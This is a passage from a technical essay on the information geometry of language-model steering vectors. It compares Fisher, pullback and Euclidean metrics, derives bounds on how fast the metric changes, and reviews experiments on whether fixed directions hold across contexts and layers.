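Richards derived the geometry from the map between layers 12 and 13, using the ordinary Euclidean inner product on layer 13's output. It therefore measures how one layer distorts its input, and may differ a great deal from the geometry of the model's predictions. Richards also shifted the centre of each loop to compare planes fairly, typically by 11 to 14 times the loop's radius, which put the loops some way from the hidden states of any real text.

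Richards reads the angle from the plane's raw coordinates, in which even an exact rotation under the metric looks like a mixture of turning and shearing. As a result, the formula overstates the angle, by a factor of 1.67 if the metric makes one of two perpendicular directions three times as long as the other. Some of the 26% could therefore reflect the shape of the metric in the two kinds of plane rather than its curvature. Consistent with this, a measure of distortion in the transport explained about 40% of the variation in the gap, though Richards leaves the cause open.

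If the difference is real, it slightly favours copying, because paths would then matter less in the directions the model uses. But we can't tell from a comparison between two kinds of plane whether the turn is large enough to affect steering in either.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment on a language model seems to have compared a transported steering vector with a copied one. Several recent methods let the direction vary with the input. *MetaSteer* (2026) learns an intervention that depends on the context, on the grounds that a global vector can't suit every context if the concept's representation varies. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) computes one vector for each pair of source and target clusters and mixes them, with more weight on clusters close to the current hidden state. In image generators, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*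 (2026) moves a hidden state along a learned curve, which amounts to adding a fixed vector when the curve is straight. All three learn from data how the direction should change, so we can't tell from their results whether a connection would have predicted the change.

Other work uses the metric to find paths between two known hidden states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight lines with shortest paths under metrics derived from hidden states or from outputs, and *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the metric. Transport instead applies when the direction is known in one context but the endpoint in the other context is unknown.

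The dual steering experiments on Gemma-3-4B come closest to testing this view, because following a fixed probe through the dual coordinates is the same as copying dual components. But their baselines were vectors built from averages over many contexts, rather than a step found in one context and reused in another.

The experiment would be fairly simple at the output layer. A researcher could find a step for a concept in one context, move it to a second context by each of the three rules, and rescale the results so that each changes the concept's log-odds there by the same amount. The rescaling matters because Levi-Civita transport adjusts a vector's length, and a researcher could do that to a copied vector without a connection. The remaining difference in off-target change would measure the benefit of the new direction. Repeating the transport along the straight lines in λ and in φ would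 show whether the choice of path matters more than the choice between transporting and copying.

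## The view that linear structure holds only where the metric is nearly constant

Copying a vector's components in λ, copying its dual components and transporting it by Levi-Civita give different results only because G changes along the path from one context to another. When two contexts lead to similar predictions, the path is short and all three methods give nearly the same vector. On the fourth view, a concept has one direction only in this local, approximate sense.

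The view allows that log-odds are linear in λ everywhere and that one probe can read a concept in every context. But which steering vector is best, how much a step changes the prediction, and what angle two concepts make all depend on G, so on this view, claims about them hold only within a region where G barely changes. That would explain why steering vectors tend to work at moderate strengths and on text similar to the text they came from. To test the view, we need to know how much change counts as "barely".

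### How fast the metric changes

The first two derivatives of the log-normaliser A are φ and G, the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors. The next in the series is their third cumulant, which gives the rate of change of G. If the hidden state moves along u, the squared length of a fixed vector v changes at the rate

d/dt v'Gv = Σ_y P(y | λ) (u·g_y)(v·g_y)², with g_y = γ_y − φ

The factor u·g_y appears because a token gains probability when its logit rises faster than the average. The mean φ also changes, but this has no first-order effect on a variance. So v gets longer if the tokens whose logits it changes most become more likely, and shorter if they become less likely.

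Suppose a step raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If that token has probability p, the squared length of the step is p(1 − p), which changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) as the logit rises. At p = 0.5, the length is momentarily constant. At p = 0.9, the squared length is falling at a rate of 80% per unit of logit.

### How far a step can go

Let R be the spread of the logit changes that a step u causes, meaning the largest u·γ_y minus the smallest. R is also the largest change in log-odds between any two tokens, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates. Dividing the formula above by v'Gv gives

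d/dt log(v'Gv) = Σ_y w_y (u·g_y), with w_y = P(y | λ)(v·g_y)² / v'Gv

The weights w_y are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the right-hand side is an average of the numbers u·g_y. None of these can be larger than R in size, because the mean logit change lies between the smallest and the largest. Over the whole step, therefore,

exp(−R) v'G(λ)v ≤ v'G(λ + u)v ≤ exp(R) v'G(λ)v for every v

Now suppose a researcher finds the best steering vector at λ and reuses it at λ + u. As for any fixed inner product, the penalty factor is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ measures how much the two metrics differ in shape. The factors exp(−R) and exp(R) allow κ to be as large as exp(2R), which gives

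penalty ≤ cosh²(R)

A more careful argument halves the exponent. The step multiplies each token's probability by exp(u·γ_y − ΔA), where ΔA, the change in A, is the same for every token. The largest multiplier is exp(R) times the smallest. Variance is the smallest mean squared deviation from any centre, so the new variance is at most the new mean squared deviation from the old mean, which is at most the largest multiplier times the old variance. Swapping the two predictions shows that the new variance is at least the smallest multiplier times the old one. So κ is at most exp(R), and the penalty is at most cosh²(R/2).

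The change in G also limits the range over which the quadratic formula for KL is accurate. The exact divergence for a step u is the integral of (1 − t) u'G(λ + tu)u from t = 0 to 1. (Entesari and colleagues give the matching formula for the divergence in the opposite direction, with t in place of 1 − t.) Inserting the bounds on G gives the third column below.

| R | Change in any squared length | True KL ÷ quadratic estimate | cosh²(R) | cosh²(R/2) |
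|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 times | 0.85 to 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 times | 0.74 to 1.44 | 2.4 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 20 times | 0.46 to 3.57 | 101 | 5.5 |

"Barely" can therefore reasonably mean that R is below about 1, where the odds between any two tokens change by at most a factor of 2.7. In that range, a copied vector is at most 27% worse than the best local one.

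Useful steering often goes further. Changing a 90–10 preference for "king" over "queen" to 10–90 shifts their log-odds by 4.4, so R is at least 4.4 and the sharper bound is at least 21. Different contexts can be even further apart. If a token has probability 0.9 in one context and 0.0001 in another, R is at least 9.1 and the bound is at least 2,250.

### Why the bound is usually too pessimistic

R depends on the two tokens with the most extreme logit changes, however unlikely they are. The true rate of change is a weighted average that usually gives almost no weight to tokens with almost no probability. If the logit changes across 250,000 tokens followed a bell curve, R would be about nine standard deviations. An R of 1 would then mean a standard deviation of 0.11 and, if the likely tokens vary as much as the rest, a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. Picozzi allowed up to 0.02 nats per step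 before recomputing the metric, which is an R of about 1.8 under the same assumptions.

The bound also assumes the worst possible probe, one split equally between the direction whose sensitivity rose most and the direction whose sensitivity fell most. Most probes will do better, and in some vocabularies no probe does nearly that badly. With the vocabulary "king", "queen", "roi", "reine" and "friend", moving from λ = (1, 1) to λ = (2, 2) gives R = 4. The upper limit on the penalty factor is then 14 under the sharper bound and 746 under cosh²(R). Every vector's squared length falls to about a fifth of its old value, but the fall is almost equal in all directions, so the best gender vector from the first context is only 0.5% worse than the best one in the second.

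Without "friend", there is no penalty for gender, because the best vector is the same in every context. The change in G still matters for other probes. For a probe that reads gender and language together, β = (1, 1), the step that is best at (0, 0) causes 4.1 times as much KL divergence as necessary at (2, 0).

A nearly constant metric is therefore sufficient for a shared direction but not necessary. The main weakness of the view is that a concept's best direction can persist across a region where G changes enormously. How far it persists depends on both the concept and the distance between the contexts.

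However, a bound that depends only on R could not be much tighter. In the four-token vocabulary, adding (1, 0) at λ1 = 2 produces 57.5% of the KL divergence that the quadratic formula predicts, and the lowest ratio the bound allows for that step is 56.8%.

### A bound based on the length of the step

Entesari and colleagues also bound the change in G, using the Euclidean length of the steering vector:

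‖G(λ + u) − G(λ)‖ ≤ 3σ³‖u‖

Here σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of unembedding vectors, and the left side is the largest change in v'Gv over all v of length 1. Their gradient result for small steps depends on this bound, which works well for that purpose.

This bound is much less informative about whether a direction stays the same. In the royal vocabulary, σ is 2, so for the step (0.5, 0) the bound allows a change of 12, although no entry of G ever exceeds 1 and the actual change is 0.21. For the same step, R is 1, so the spread-based bound guarantees that every squared length stays between 0.37 and 2.72 times its old value.

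The more serious problem is that the norm-based bound limits only the absolute change in G. The best steering vector is proportional to G⁻¹β, so it depends heavily on the directions where G is small, and a change that is tiny compared with G's largest eigenvalue can completely alter G in those directions. The bound also depends on how the vocabulary is listed. Listing every token twice would multiply σ³ by 2.8 but leave G and R unchanged.

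Steering early in a response changes the words that follow, and so changes the contexts over which a later metric is averaged. The norm-based approach covers this effect, while R at a single position does not. Entesari and colleagues also bound the effect by √V σ³ times the summed lengths of the earlier steering vectors, where V is the vocabulary size.

### No region has an exactly constant metric

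A finite vocabulary rules out any region where G is constant and linear structure would therefore be exact. A is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, so it is analytic, and its values on any short stretch of a line determine its values on the whole line. If v'Gv were constant along a short stretch in the direction v, A would be quadratic along that entire line. But A can't grow faster than linearly, because moving by tv changes it by at most |t| times the largest |v·γ_y|. The quadratic term must therefore be zero, which means that v changes every logit by the same amount and doesn't affect the prediction. So the length of any step that does affect the prediction changes as we move in the direction of that step.

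A fixed inner product only requires G to keep the same shape, so its overall size may vary. In two or more dimensions, even this weaker condition can't hold. Suppose G(λ) = c(λ)M throughout some region, with M invertible, and choose coordinates in which M is the identity, so that G₁₁ = c and G₁₂ = 0. Then ∂₂G₁₁ = ∂₁G₁₂, because both are the same third derivative of A. The right side is zero, so c doesn't change along the second axis. The same argument works for every other axis, so c is constant. That would make G constant, which we have just seen is impossible.

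So no finite vocabulary gives every probe a fixed best steering vector, even within a small region, since that would require G to have a fixed shape there. Individual concepts can still have a fixed best steering vector. Gender and language each have one in the royal vocabulary, but a probe combining the two doesn't.

G would be constant if the unembedding vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, since the third cumulant of a Gaussian is zero, but an exact Gaussian would require infinitely many tokens. A large vocabulary might come close when the model spreads its prediction over many tokens. After most text, only a few hundred tokens or fewer are plausible, and there is no reason to expect their unembedding vectors to be roughly Gaussian.

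### A flat space can still have a changing metric

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) treats hidden states as points on a smooth curved surface and argues that a straight line between two nearby states approximates the shortest path, with an error on the order of their squared distance. On this account, vector arithmetic such as king − man + woman works locally but may fail between distant points.

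Mabrok also measured curvature in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 hidden states per layer. The measure is the share of variance among each hidden state's nearest neighbours that lies outside their best-fitting plane. This share was of the order of 10⁻⁵ in every layer.

This doesn't show that one direction should work over long distances, because the measure uses ordinary Euclidean distance between hidden states and doesn't involve G. The four-token vocabulary is flat under both the Euclidean and the Fisher metric, yet G varies strongly across it. The shortest path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) under G passes through (0.70, 0.45), while the straight line passes through (0.70, 0.35). The path bends because G changes from place to place, and that change can be large even where both kinds of curvature are zero.

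In the same example, the metric is exactly constant in the arcsin coordinates that turn the space into a flat square. But log-odds are not linear in those coordinates, so a fixed step no longer shifts them by a fixed amount. In a language model, we generally can't have both a constant metric and linear log-odds, and the usual methods for reading and steering concepts depend on the log-odds.

### Measurements in image generators

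The most thorough measurements of how such a metric varies come from earlier work on images. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Their metric measures how much the picture changes when the code changes slightly, using a network trained to approximate human perception.

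They computed this metric at up to 1,000 random codes per model. For each pair of codes they compared, they took the eigenvectors of the first metric and measured their squared lengths under the second. They then correlated the logarithms of those lengths with the logarithms of the second metric's eigenvalues. A high correlation means that directions with a large effect on one picture also have a large effect on the other.

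| Latent space | Mean correlation of logarithms | Mean correlation of raw values |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.934 | 0.658 |
| StyleGAN (faces), Z space | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| StyleGAN (faces), W space | 0.878 | 0.780 |

Across four StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 models, the log-scale figure was 0.62 to 0.73 in Z, the space of the original random codes, and 0.87 to 0.90 in W, an intermediate space that the model computes from Z. Wang and Ponce concluded that a "global" metric makes sense and estimated one for each model by averaging the matrices entry by entry. They used the metric's eigenvectors as coordinates when searching for the code that reproduces a given picture. This reduced the error in seven of eight comparisons. In the other, the model PGGAN reproduced its own pictures, and the error rose from 0.027 to 0.045.

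The correlations are less reassuring for steering than they look, because the eigenvalues span so many orders of magnitude that a metric can vary a lot and still correlate well on a log scale. If BigGAN's eigenvalues were spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, a correlation of 0.934 would leave a typical error of about a factor of four, too high or too low. The change in sensitivity could then easily differ between two directions by a factor of 17, which allows a penalty factor of nearly 5. The lower correlations between raw values, which depend mainly on the few largest eigenvalues, also suggest substantial variation.

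Wang and Ponce warn that their statistic depends on how much the metric differs between directions, as well as on how much it changes from place to place. A metric that is the same everywhere and equal in all directions would have no variation to correlate, so metrics that are closer to equal in all directions tend to score lower. This can't explain why StyleGAN's W space scores higher than its Z space, because W's metric is the closer of the two to equal in all directions. The metric does seem to vary less from place to place in W. StyleGAN can reach such a space because the network between Z and W can bend the coordinates, which a language model's output layer can't do if log-odds are to stay linear.

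### Measurements in language models

No published study seems to have measured how the shape of G at the output layer varies across many contexts. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, come closest, although they used the pullback metric on a model's input embeddings. They took 200 short messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, made 50 versions of each by changing one token, and measured the distance from one version to another in three ways: using the metric at the starting prompt, averaging the lengths given by the metrics at the two prompts, and adding up lengths along the straight line between them. If the metric were constant, all three would agree.

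In Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, the distance along the line had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual divergence between predictions, compared with 0.21 for Euclidean distance. So a metric defined for tiny steps can rank the effects of whole-word edits quite well if we account for how it changes along the line. But we can't tell from a rank correlation how much the metric changed, or whether it changed in shape or only in size.

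Picozzi's steering experiments show more directly that predictions from the metric at the starting point become less accurate as steps get larger. Picozzi used that metric to predict how much less KL divergence a Fisher step would cause than a Euclidean step with the same effect on the target. Across 11 models, the measured advantage was on average 0.918 times the prediction at the smallest of three strengths, 0.860 times at the middle one and 0.755 times at the largest. The ratio fell with strength in every model.

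The local view predicts the steady decline, but most of the advantage remained even at the largest strength. Part of the decline probably comes from how the Fisher step is chosen. It favours directions in which the starting metric is small, and it must be longer than the Euclidean step to have the same effect on the target, so it is more exposed to any increase in sensitivity along the way.

These steps were at inner layers, so we can't attribute the whole decline to changes in G. Picozzi shows that the first correction to the quadratic formula at an inner layer has two parts. One is the third cumulant of the unembedding vectors, carried back to that layer, and the other comes from the curvature of the layers after it. The third cumulant is the complete correction only where the remaining map to the logits is linear, as it is from the final hidden state.

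The steering experiments of Entesari and colleagues suggest that a fixed metric can remain useful well outside the range where the bound keeps the penalty small. Their vectors caused 47.5 nats of KL divergence in LFM2.5-1.2B, which averages at least 0.09 nats per token. If the logit changes follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an R of roughly 4, where the sharper bound allows a penalty factor as large as 14. Yet in a separate comparison of rewards, the metric computed before steering did at least as well as metrics recomputed along the way. Entesari and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show their steps were small enough for the theorem to apply, and the estimate of R suggests that many were not.

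## Whether the answer carries over to earlier layers

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a vector to a hidden state h partway through the network, and rarely to the final hidden state λ. The remaining layers then compute λ = f(h). This is the first point on which the views clearly differ. Averaging a metric and transporting a vector both have direct counterparts at an earlier layer, because one can measure how a step there changes the prediction. The view that directions need no metric is harder to extend. It relied on the fact that adding a vector to λ changes log-odds by the same amount in every context, which is generally not true of adding a vector to h, because f is not linear.

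### How a constant vector reaches the output

The effect of a small step v depends on the Jacobian J(h), the matrix of partial derivatives of f:

f(h + v) ≈ f(h) + J(h)v

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) used the Jacobian of a single layer to predict that layer's response to small added vectors, with an error of about 5%. The error may grow when an added vector's effect passes through many layers.

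At the last layer J is the identity, so v has the same effect on log-odds in every context. At an earlier layer, the same v reaches the last layer as J(h)v, which differs between contexts. A fixed probe β on the final hidden state likewise corresponds to a covector J(h)'β at the earlier layer that changes with context, since β·J(h)v = (J(h)'β)·v.

The function f also depends on the text. Attention layers combine the hidden state at one token with those at earlier tokens, so the same h can lead to different predictions after different texts. If f were a single invertible function, the components of J(h)⁻¹v would vary, but the vector would still be constant according to the exponential connection. Because f changes with the text, J(h)⁻¹v can differ even between two identical hidden states.

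Substituting J(h)v into the formula for KL divergence gives the pullback metric:

KL ≈ ½ (Jv)'G(Jv) = ½ v'(J'GJ)v

If J and G are invertible, the minimum-disturbance direction is proportional to

(J'GJ)⁻¹J'β = J⁻¹G⁻¹β

J(h) maps this step to G⁻¹β, the best step at the last layer. A fixed v is therefore best in every context only if J(h)v always points along G⁻¹β, even though J and G both change with context.

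Wang and colleagues derive how much more KL divergence a vector v causes than the best step does, for the same change in the probe's reading. Their formula for the ratio simplifies to 1/cos²θ, where θ is the angle between v and the best step under the pullback metric. At 30 degrees, v causes a third more KL divergence, and at 60 degrees it causes four times as much.

### What the final normalization does

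Even just before the output layer, adding a vector may not have a constant effect. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state h by σ(h), the root mean square of its entries, before computing logits. (It also multiplies each entry by a learned number, which we can absorb into the unembedding vectors.) The log-odds of token a against token b are then

(γ_a − γ_b)·h / σ(h)

The numerator is linear in h, so a fixed probe can still identify which of the two tokens is more likely. But adding a steering vector v also changes σ. If v has zero dot product with γ_a − γ_b, adding it before the normalization multiplies the log-odds of a against b by σ(h)/σ(h + v), whereas adding it afterward would leave them unchanged.

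The vocabulary of king, queen, roi and reine shows the effect. We add the gender vector (1, 0) to three hidden states of equal length, before the normalization:

| Starting h | Change in log-odds, queen against king | Change in log-odds, roi against king |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.41) | +1.63 | −0.52 |
| (1, 1) | +0.53 | −0.74 |
| (1.41, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding v after the normalization would give +2 and 0 in every row. In the last row, adding v before the normalization changes nothing, because v only makes h longer and the normalization removes the extra length.

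The problem is smaller in a model with thousands of dimensions than in two, because most steering vectors are then nearly perpendicular to the hidden state. A perpendicular step a tenth as long as h reduces the log-odds of unrelated pairs by only 0.5%, but one as long as h reduces them by 29%, and steering experiments do use steps of that size. For small steps, treating a vector's effect on log-odds as fixed is therefore still a good approximation after the final normalization.

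### Why earlier layers might still use fixed directions

One argument for fixed directions doesn't involve the output. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the hidden state and passes on the sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Every attention head and every block of neurons begins by multiplying the normalized hidden state by a fixed weight matrix W. Apart from the normalization, adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the result by Wv in every context, so a component that responds to a concept along one direction in one context will receive the same signal from the same vector in another. The residual stream also carries v to the last layer, along with everything the layers in between add in response.

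This is a reason to expect fixed directions even where the distance between predictions varies a lot. But it guarantees only that adding v changes each component's input by the same amount in every context. The component's output can still depend on context. For example, a simple neuron might output w·h when that number is positive and zero otherwise. Adding v always changes its input by w·v, but a small step along v changes its output only in contexts where the neuron is active.

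*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that earlier layers combine concepts by addition. If a hidden state is a sum of concept vectors whose strengths vary, each vector points in a direction in which nearby hidden states also vary. If a concept is instead arranged in a circle, the line from the centre to a point on the circle is perpendicular to the direction in which nearby points vary. The researchers therefore split each hidden state into a part along the directions of local variation and a part perpendicular to them.

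One test of the method used a small network that did two tasks at once, adding numbers modulo 53 and reproducing a list of eight numbers. Such networks represent modular addition with circles. Keeping only the part along local variation preserved reproduction almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance accuracy. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but badly damaged reproduction.

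In language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the content that Mackey and colleagues could interpret lay in the first part, with exceptions in tasks known to involve curved structure. They measured interpretability with a linear tool, which may have favoured linear content. Fixed directions probably describe much of what earlier layers represent, but concepts such as days of the week need something else.

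### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

One could object that the coordinates of an earlier layer are as arbitrary as those at the output. Picozzi points out that we can apply any invertible linear map M to a hidden layer and undo it in the computation that follows without changing any prediction.

The objection doesn't affect the claim that a vector is constant. If v is the same in every context, so is Mv. A nonlinear change of coordinates could turn a constant vector into a varying one, but a layer that starts with a matrix multiplication can't undo a nonlinear change by adjusting its weights. Linear reading therefore restricts the choice to a family of coordinate systems, and the same vectors are constant in all of them. This gives a flat connection without a metric, which lends some support at earlier layers to the view that directions need no metric. However, a constant vector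 no longer has a constant effect on log-odds at those layers.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) proves that normalization restricts the choice of coordinates further. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by its size. If M stretches some directions more than others, it changes the sizes of different hidden states by different factors, and no fixed matrix after the normalization can correct for them all. The weights can absorb M only if it is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform change of scale. Picozzi's statement remains true because it allows any compensation, including undoing M before the normalization, although the original architecture has no weights that can do this.

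| Claim about an earlier layer | Survives any invertible linear map | Survives the maps that RMSNorm allows |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector is added in every context | Yes | Yes |
| A step changes a probe's reading by a given amount | Yes | Yes |
| A step is the minimum-disturbance direction | Yes | Yes |
| Two concept vectors make a given angle | No | Yes |
| The probe and the steering vector point the same way | No | Yes |

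The third row holds for the exact direction. A regularised solution carries over only if the regularising term changes along with the coordinates. When Picozzi transformed that term correctly, the step matched the original to within 10⁻¹². Resetting the term to the identity changed the step substantially.

Euclidean angles are therefore less arbitrary in a normalized network than the argument about training loss suggests. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) studied the separate question of whether these angles track predictions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they compared the angles between hidden states at each layer with the divergence between the model's predictions. At the fourth token from the end, which differed from passage to passage, angle and divergence were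 unrelated in early layers and became positively correlated in roughly the last third of the network. Straight-line distances at that position had no stable relationship with predictions at any depth, because the lengths of the hidden states varied for reasons unrelated to the predictions.

Haim and McNamee suggest that different inner products may suit different depths. Their results support this, but early layers also compute information used to predict later words, which a comparison of next-token predictions would not measure.

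### A test that changes only the metric

*FishBack* is the most direct test of whether the pullback metric helps in practice. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11; Llama-3-8B at layers 8, 16 and 24; and Qwen3-8B at layers 6, 18 and 27. The concepts were the three verb changes that Park and colleagues had used, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". For each concept, Wang and colleagues used 50 contexts from web text, or 100 for Qwen3-8B.

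They raised the target form's share of the verb pairs' probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and compared two methods only where both reached the same level in the same context. They measured side effects as the KL divergence among tokens outside the verb pairs, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to add up to one.

The most informative comparison replaces the pullback metric with the identity and changes nothing else. Both versions recompute J'β as the hidden state moves, so the difference comes from the metric. The table gives each alternative's side effects divided by those of the pullback method, pooled over the early and middle layers of the larger models and all four layers of GPT-2 Small.

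| Model | Identity metric, median ratio | Middle half of cases | Cases where the pullback metric did better | Difference of means, median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.82 | 80% | 1.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.79 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 70% | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.45 | 1.38 to 4.84 | 87% | 1.77 |

Correcting the metric clearly helps, though much less than the condition numbers would allow. The Qwen3-8B ratio is the least reliable of the three because it describes an unusual subset of cases. The identity version reached only 23–36% of its targets on that model, compared with 68–75% for the pullback version. On Llama-3-8B, both versions reached at least 98%.

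The exact sizes are hard to interpret, partly because the method doesn't apply the minimum-disturbance direction as the formula gives it. The formula's direction sometimes made too little progress on the concept, so Wang and colleagues fixed the angle between the step and J'β at 60 degrees in the larger models and about 73 degrees in GPT-2 Small. In the larger models, the formula's direction was typically only 30 to 47 degrees from J'β, so the applied step turned further from J'β than the formula specifies. The exact step might do better or worse.

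Second, the measure of side effects ignores probability that moves between the verb pairs and all other tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little because the verb pairs have a small share of the probability. But they selected contexts by Park and colleagues' rule, which requires those pairs to have at least 70% of it, so the measure could miss much of the possible damage.

### How the gain depends on depth

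In the two larger models, the advantage over the identity metric was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through the network. When the other steering methods are included, only 1 of 18 comparisons at that depth was significant for Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 for Qwen3-8B, compared with all 18 at Qwen3-8B's middle layer. This fits Haim and McNamee's finding that Euclidean angles start to track predictions in about the last third of similar models.

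GPT-2 Small shows the opposite trend. The share of significant comparisons rose from 10 of 16 at layer 3 to 18 of 18 at layer 11, the deepest layer tested.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading advantage to the metric's condition number, which fell by a factor of three in Llama-3-8B and forty in Qwen3-8B between the early and deep layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the condition number at Qwen3-8B's deep layer was still about 2,900, which by Kantorovich's inequality allows a penalty factor of more than 700. The probe's position relative to the metric's eigenvectors must also matter. Consistent with this, the gain correlated with a measure of how strongly the concept's direction affects the prediction, at 0.50 and 0.62 in the deep layers of the two models. In GPT-2 Small's deepest layer that correlation was −0.41, which Wang and colleagues don't explain.

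They also tried using the output metric G at the earlier layers without carrying it back through J. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, this method caused 1.35 to 3.56 times as much side effect as the pullback metric, depending on the layer. The side-effect comparison on Llama-3-8B was inconclusive. The method also reached far fewer targets than the pullback metric in the larger models, only 22–37% on Llama-3-8B and 13–20% on Qwen3-8B. These results are a reason for caution about using the causal inner product in the middle of a network, since it also comes from the unembedding vectors.

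None of these experiments tests a fixed averaged metric, because the method computes a new direction in each context and updates it along the path. Picozzi's reusable updates remain the closest test. Still, the last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much a fixed vector increases side effects. A difference of means is the same vector in every context, and it had a median of 1.4 to 2.2 times the side effects of a direction computed afresh. That vector was not chosen to minimise side effects, so a better fixed vector might reduce the gap.

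On the larger models, Wang and colleagues computed the Jacobian J only at the start of each path and then held it fixed. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results. They attribute the lower accuracy to errors in estimating J. So the Jacobian seems stable enough within a single context for one estimate to work across 30 steps.

### Fixed vectors from an averaged Jacobian

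In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages J across contexts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) clearly describes the calculation. The method finds the Jacobian from one token's hidden state at some layer to the final state at the same token or a later one, and averages it over many texts and pairs of tokens.

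Multiplying the transpose of the averaged Jacobian by a word's unembedding vector gives one fixed vector per word at each layer. Murphy and Brostow computed these J-lens vectors for 23 language models, mostly from 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, and used them to steer the models on other texts.

Averaging is justified for the intended effect. To first order, and ignoring changes in the final normalization, the mean effect of a fixed step on a word's logit equals the step's dot product with the J-lens vector. However, the J-lens vector is a covector, and it is the most effective step only for a given Euclidean length. If the aim is the least disturbance instead, the best fixed vector is

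v ∝ (mean of J'GJ)⁻¹ (mean of J'β)

by the same argument as for the averaged Fisher metric at the output. The J-lens supplies the second factor and in effect replaces the first with the identity. The first factor also requires averaging the complete product J'GJ, because the average Jacobian can hide large effects. If a step changes λ by w in half of all contexts and by −w in the other half, the averages cancel to zero although the step disturbs every prediction.

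Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that this concern is realistic. In four language models, the singular values of the average Jacobian looked quite different from those of individual Jacobians. The paper defines a direction's context coherence as the length of its average effect across contexts divided by the average length of its effect. This ratio is 1 only if the effect points the same way in every context, and 0 if the effects cancel.

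The J-lens favours directions with high coherence, large effects and little change from one token to the next. Ostrow and colleagues found that, on new text, the leading J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones, and coherence fell steadily further down the ranking. So some directions in earlier layers do act alike across contexts. But because the J-lens selects for such directions, these results don't show that a typical concept has one.

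Murphy and Brostow tested steering on a broader range of words, using 300 that were not chosen for coherence. In 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, they added each word's vector, scaled to the length of a typical hidden state, about halfway through the network. They did this at every position from the 16th onward in 16 new prompts. In 18 of the models, 92–100% of the words became the most likely of 1,500 candidates. In Qwen3-8B, only 52% did, but steering at 73% of the network's depth raised this to 98.7%.

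The vectors also predicted side effects on the other candidate words. Across those words, the predicted and measured changes had a mean rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words.

This is strong evidence that a fixed vector at an earlier layer can promote a chosen word in texts that weren't used to build the vector. It is weaker evidence about side effects in any one context. A step that large can make a word the top prediction even if its effect varies a lot between prompts, and Murphy and Brostow didn't compare the total disturbance with that of the best local step. Their low figure for Qwen3-8B is similar to the trouble Wang and colleagues had with the identity metric in the same model's middle layers. The results differ deeper in the network, where the identity method still reached only 23% of its targets, but the two experiments used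 different concepts and step sizes.

Comparing J-lens vectors between models gives some support to the idea of a single non-Euclidean inner product. Murphy and Brostow compared which words have similar vectors in models from different families, scoring perfect agreement as 1. Late in the network, the score was 0.78 with Euclidean angles and 0.91 with the covariance of the hidden states as the inner product. The covariance-based measure stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates. A fixed inner product estimated from many contexts can therefore capture structure that models share, but this doesn't show that it minimises disturbance.

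Mackey and colleagues raise a different problem. Real text produces hidden states in only a small part of the available space, but J also describes the effects of steps that leave that part. They prove that, under mild conditions, one can change the average Jacobian almost arbitrarily without changing the model's output on real text. When they kept only the directions in which real hidden states vary, the J-lens worked much worse in middle and late layers, because contributions from different contexts largely cancelled. This problem matters most when a J-lens vector is used to read what a model represents. It matters less for steering, which deliberately moves the hidden state away from where the text put it, so a steering vector has to reflect how the network responds to unusual states.

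## Whether fixed directions behave the same across contexts

The views also differ on whether a fixed probe or steering vector should keep working when the context changes. It should if directions need no metric, or if one averaged metric is enough. If linear structure is only local, the vector should work less well the further a text is from the contexts that produced the vector. Several recent studies have found failures in new contexts, including complete reversals. Most of them measure angles and distances with the ordinary Euclidean inner product, so a failure could have any of four causes.

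### Four ways a fixed direction can fail

- **Changed metric.** The vector still moves the concept, but it disturbs other predictions more, or a different vector has become the best choice.
- **Re-encoded concept.** The model represents the concept along a different direction in the new context.
- **Poor estimate.** One direction would work in both contexts, but the training examples led researchers to a different one.
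- **Too few dimensions.** The concept varies along a curve or around a circle, so no single direction can describe it.

Some failures of a fixed direction can't come from the metric. Neither a probe's reading nor the change in log-odds from a small step v at an earlier layer, (J(h)'β)·v, depends on the metric G. At the output, where J is the identity, the steering vector M⁻¹β raises the concept's log-odds in every context even if M is the wrong inner product, because β'M⁻¹β is positive for every positive definite M.

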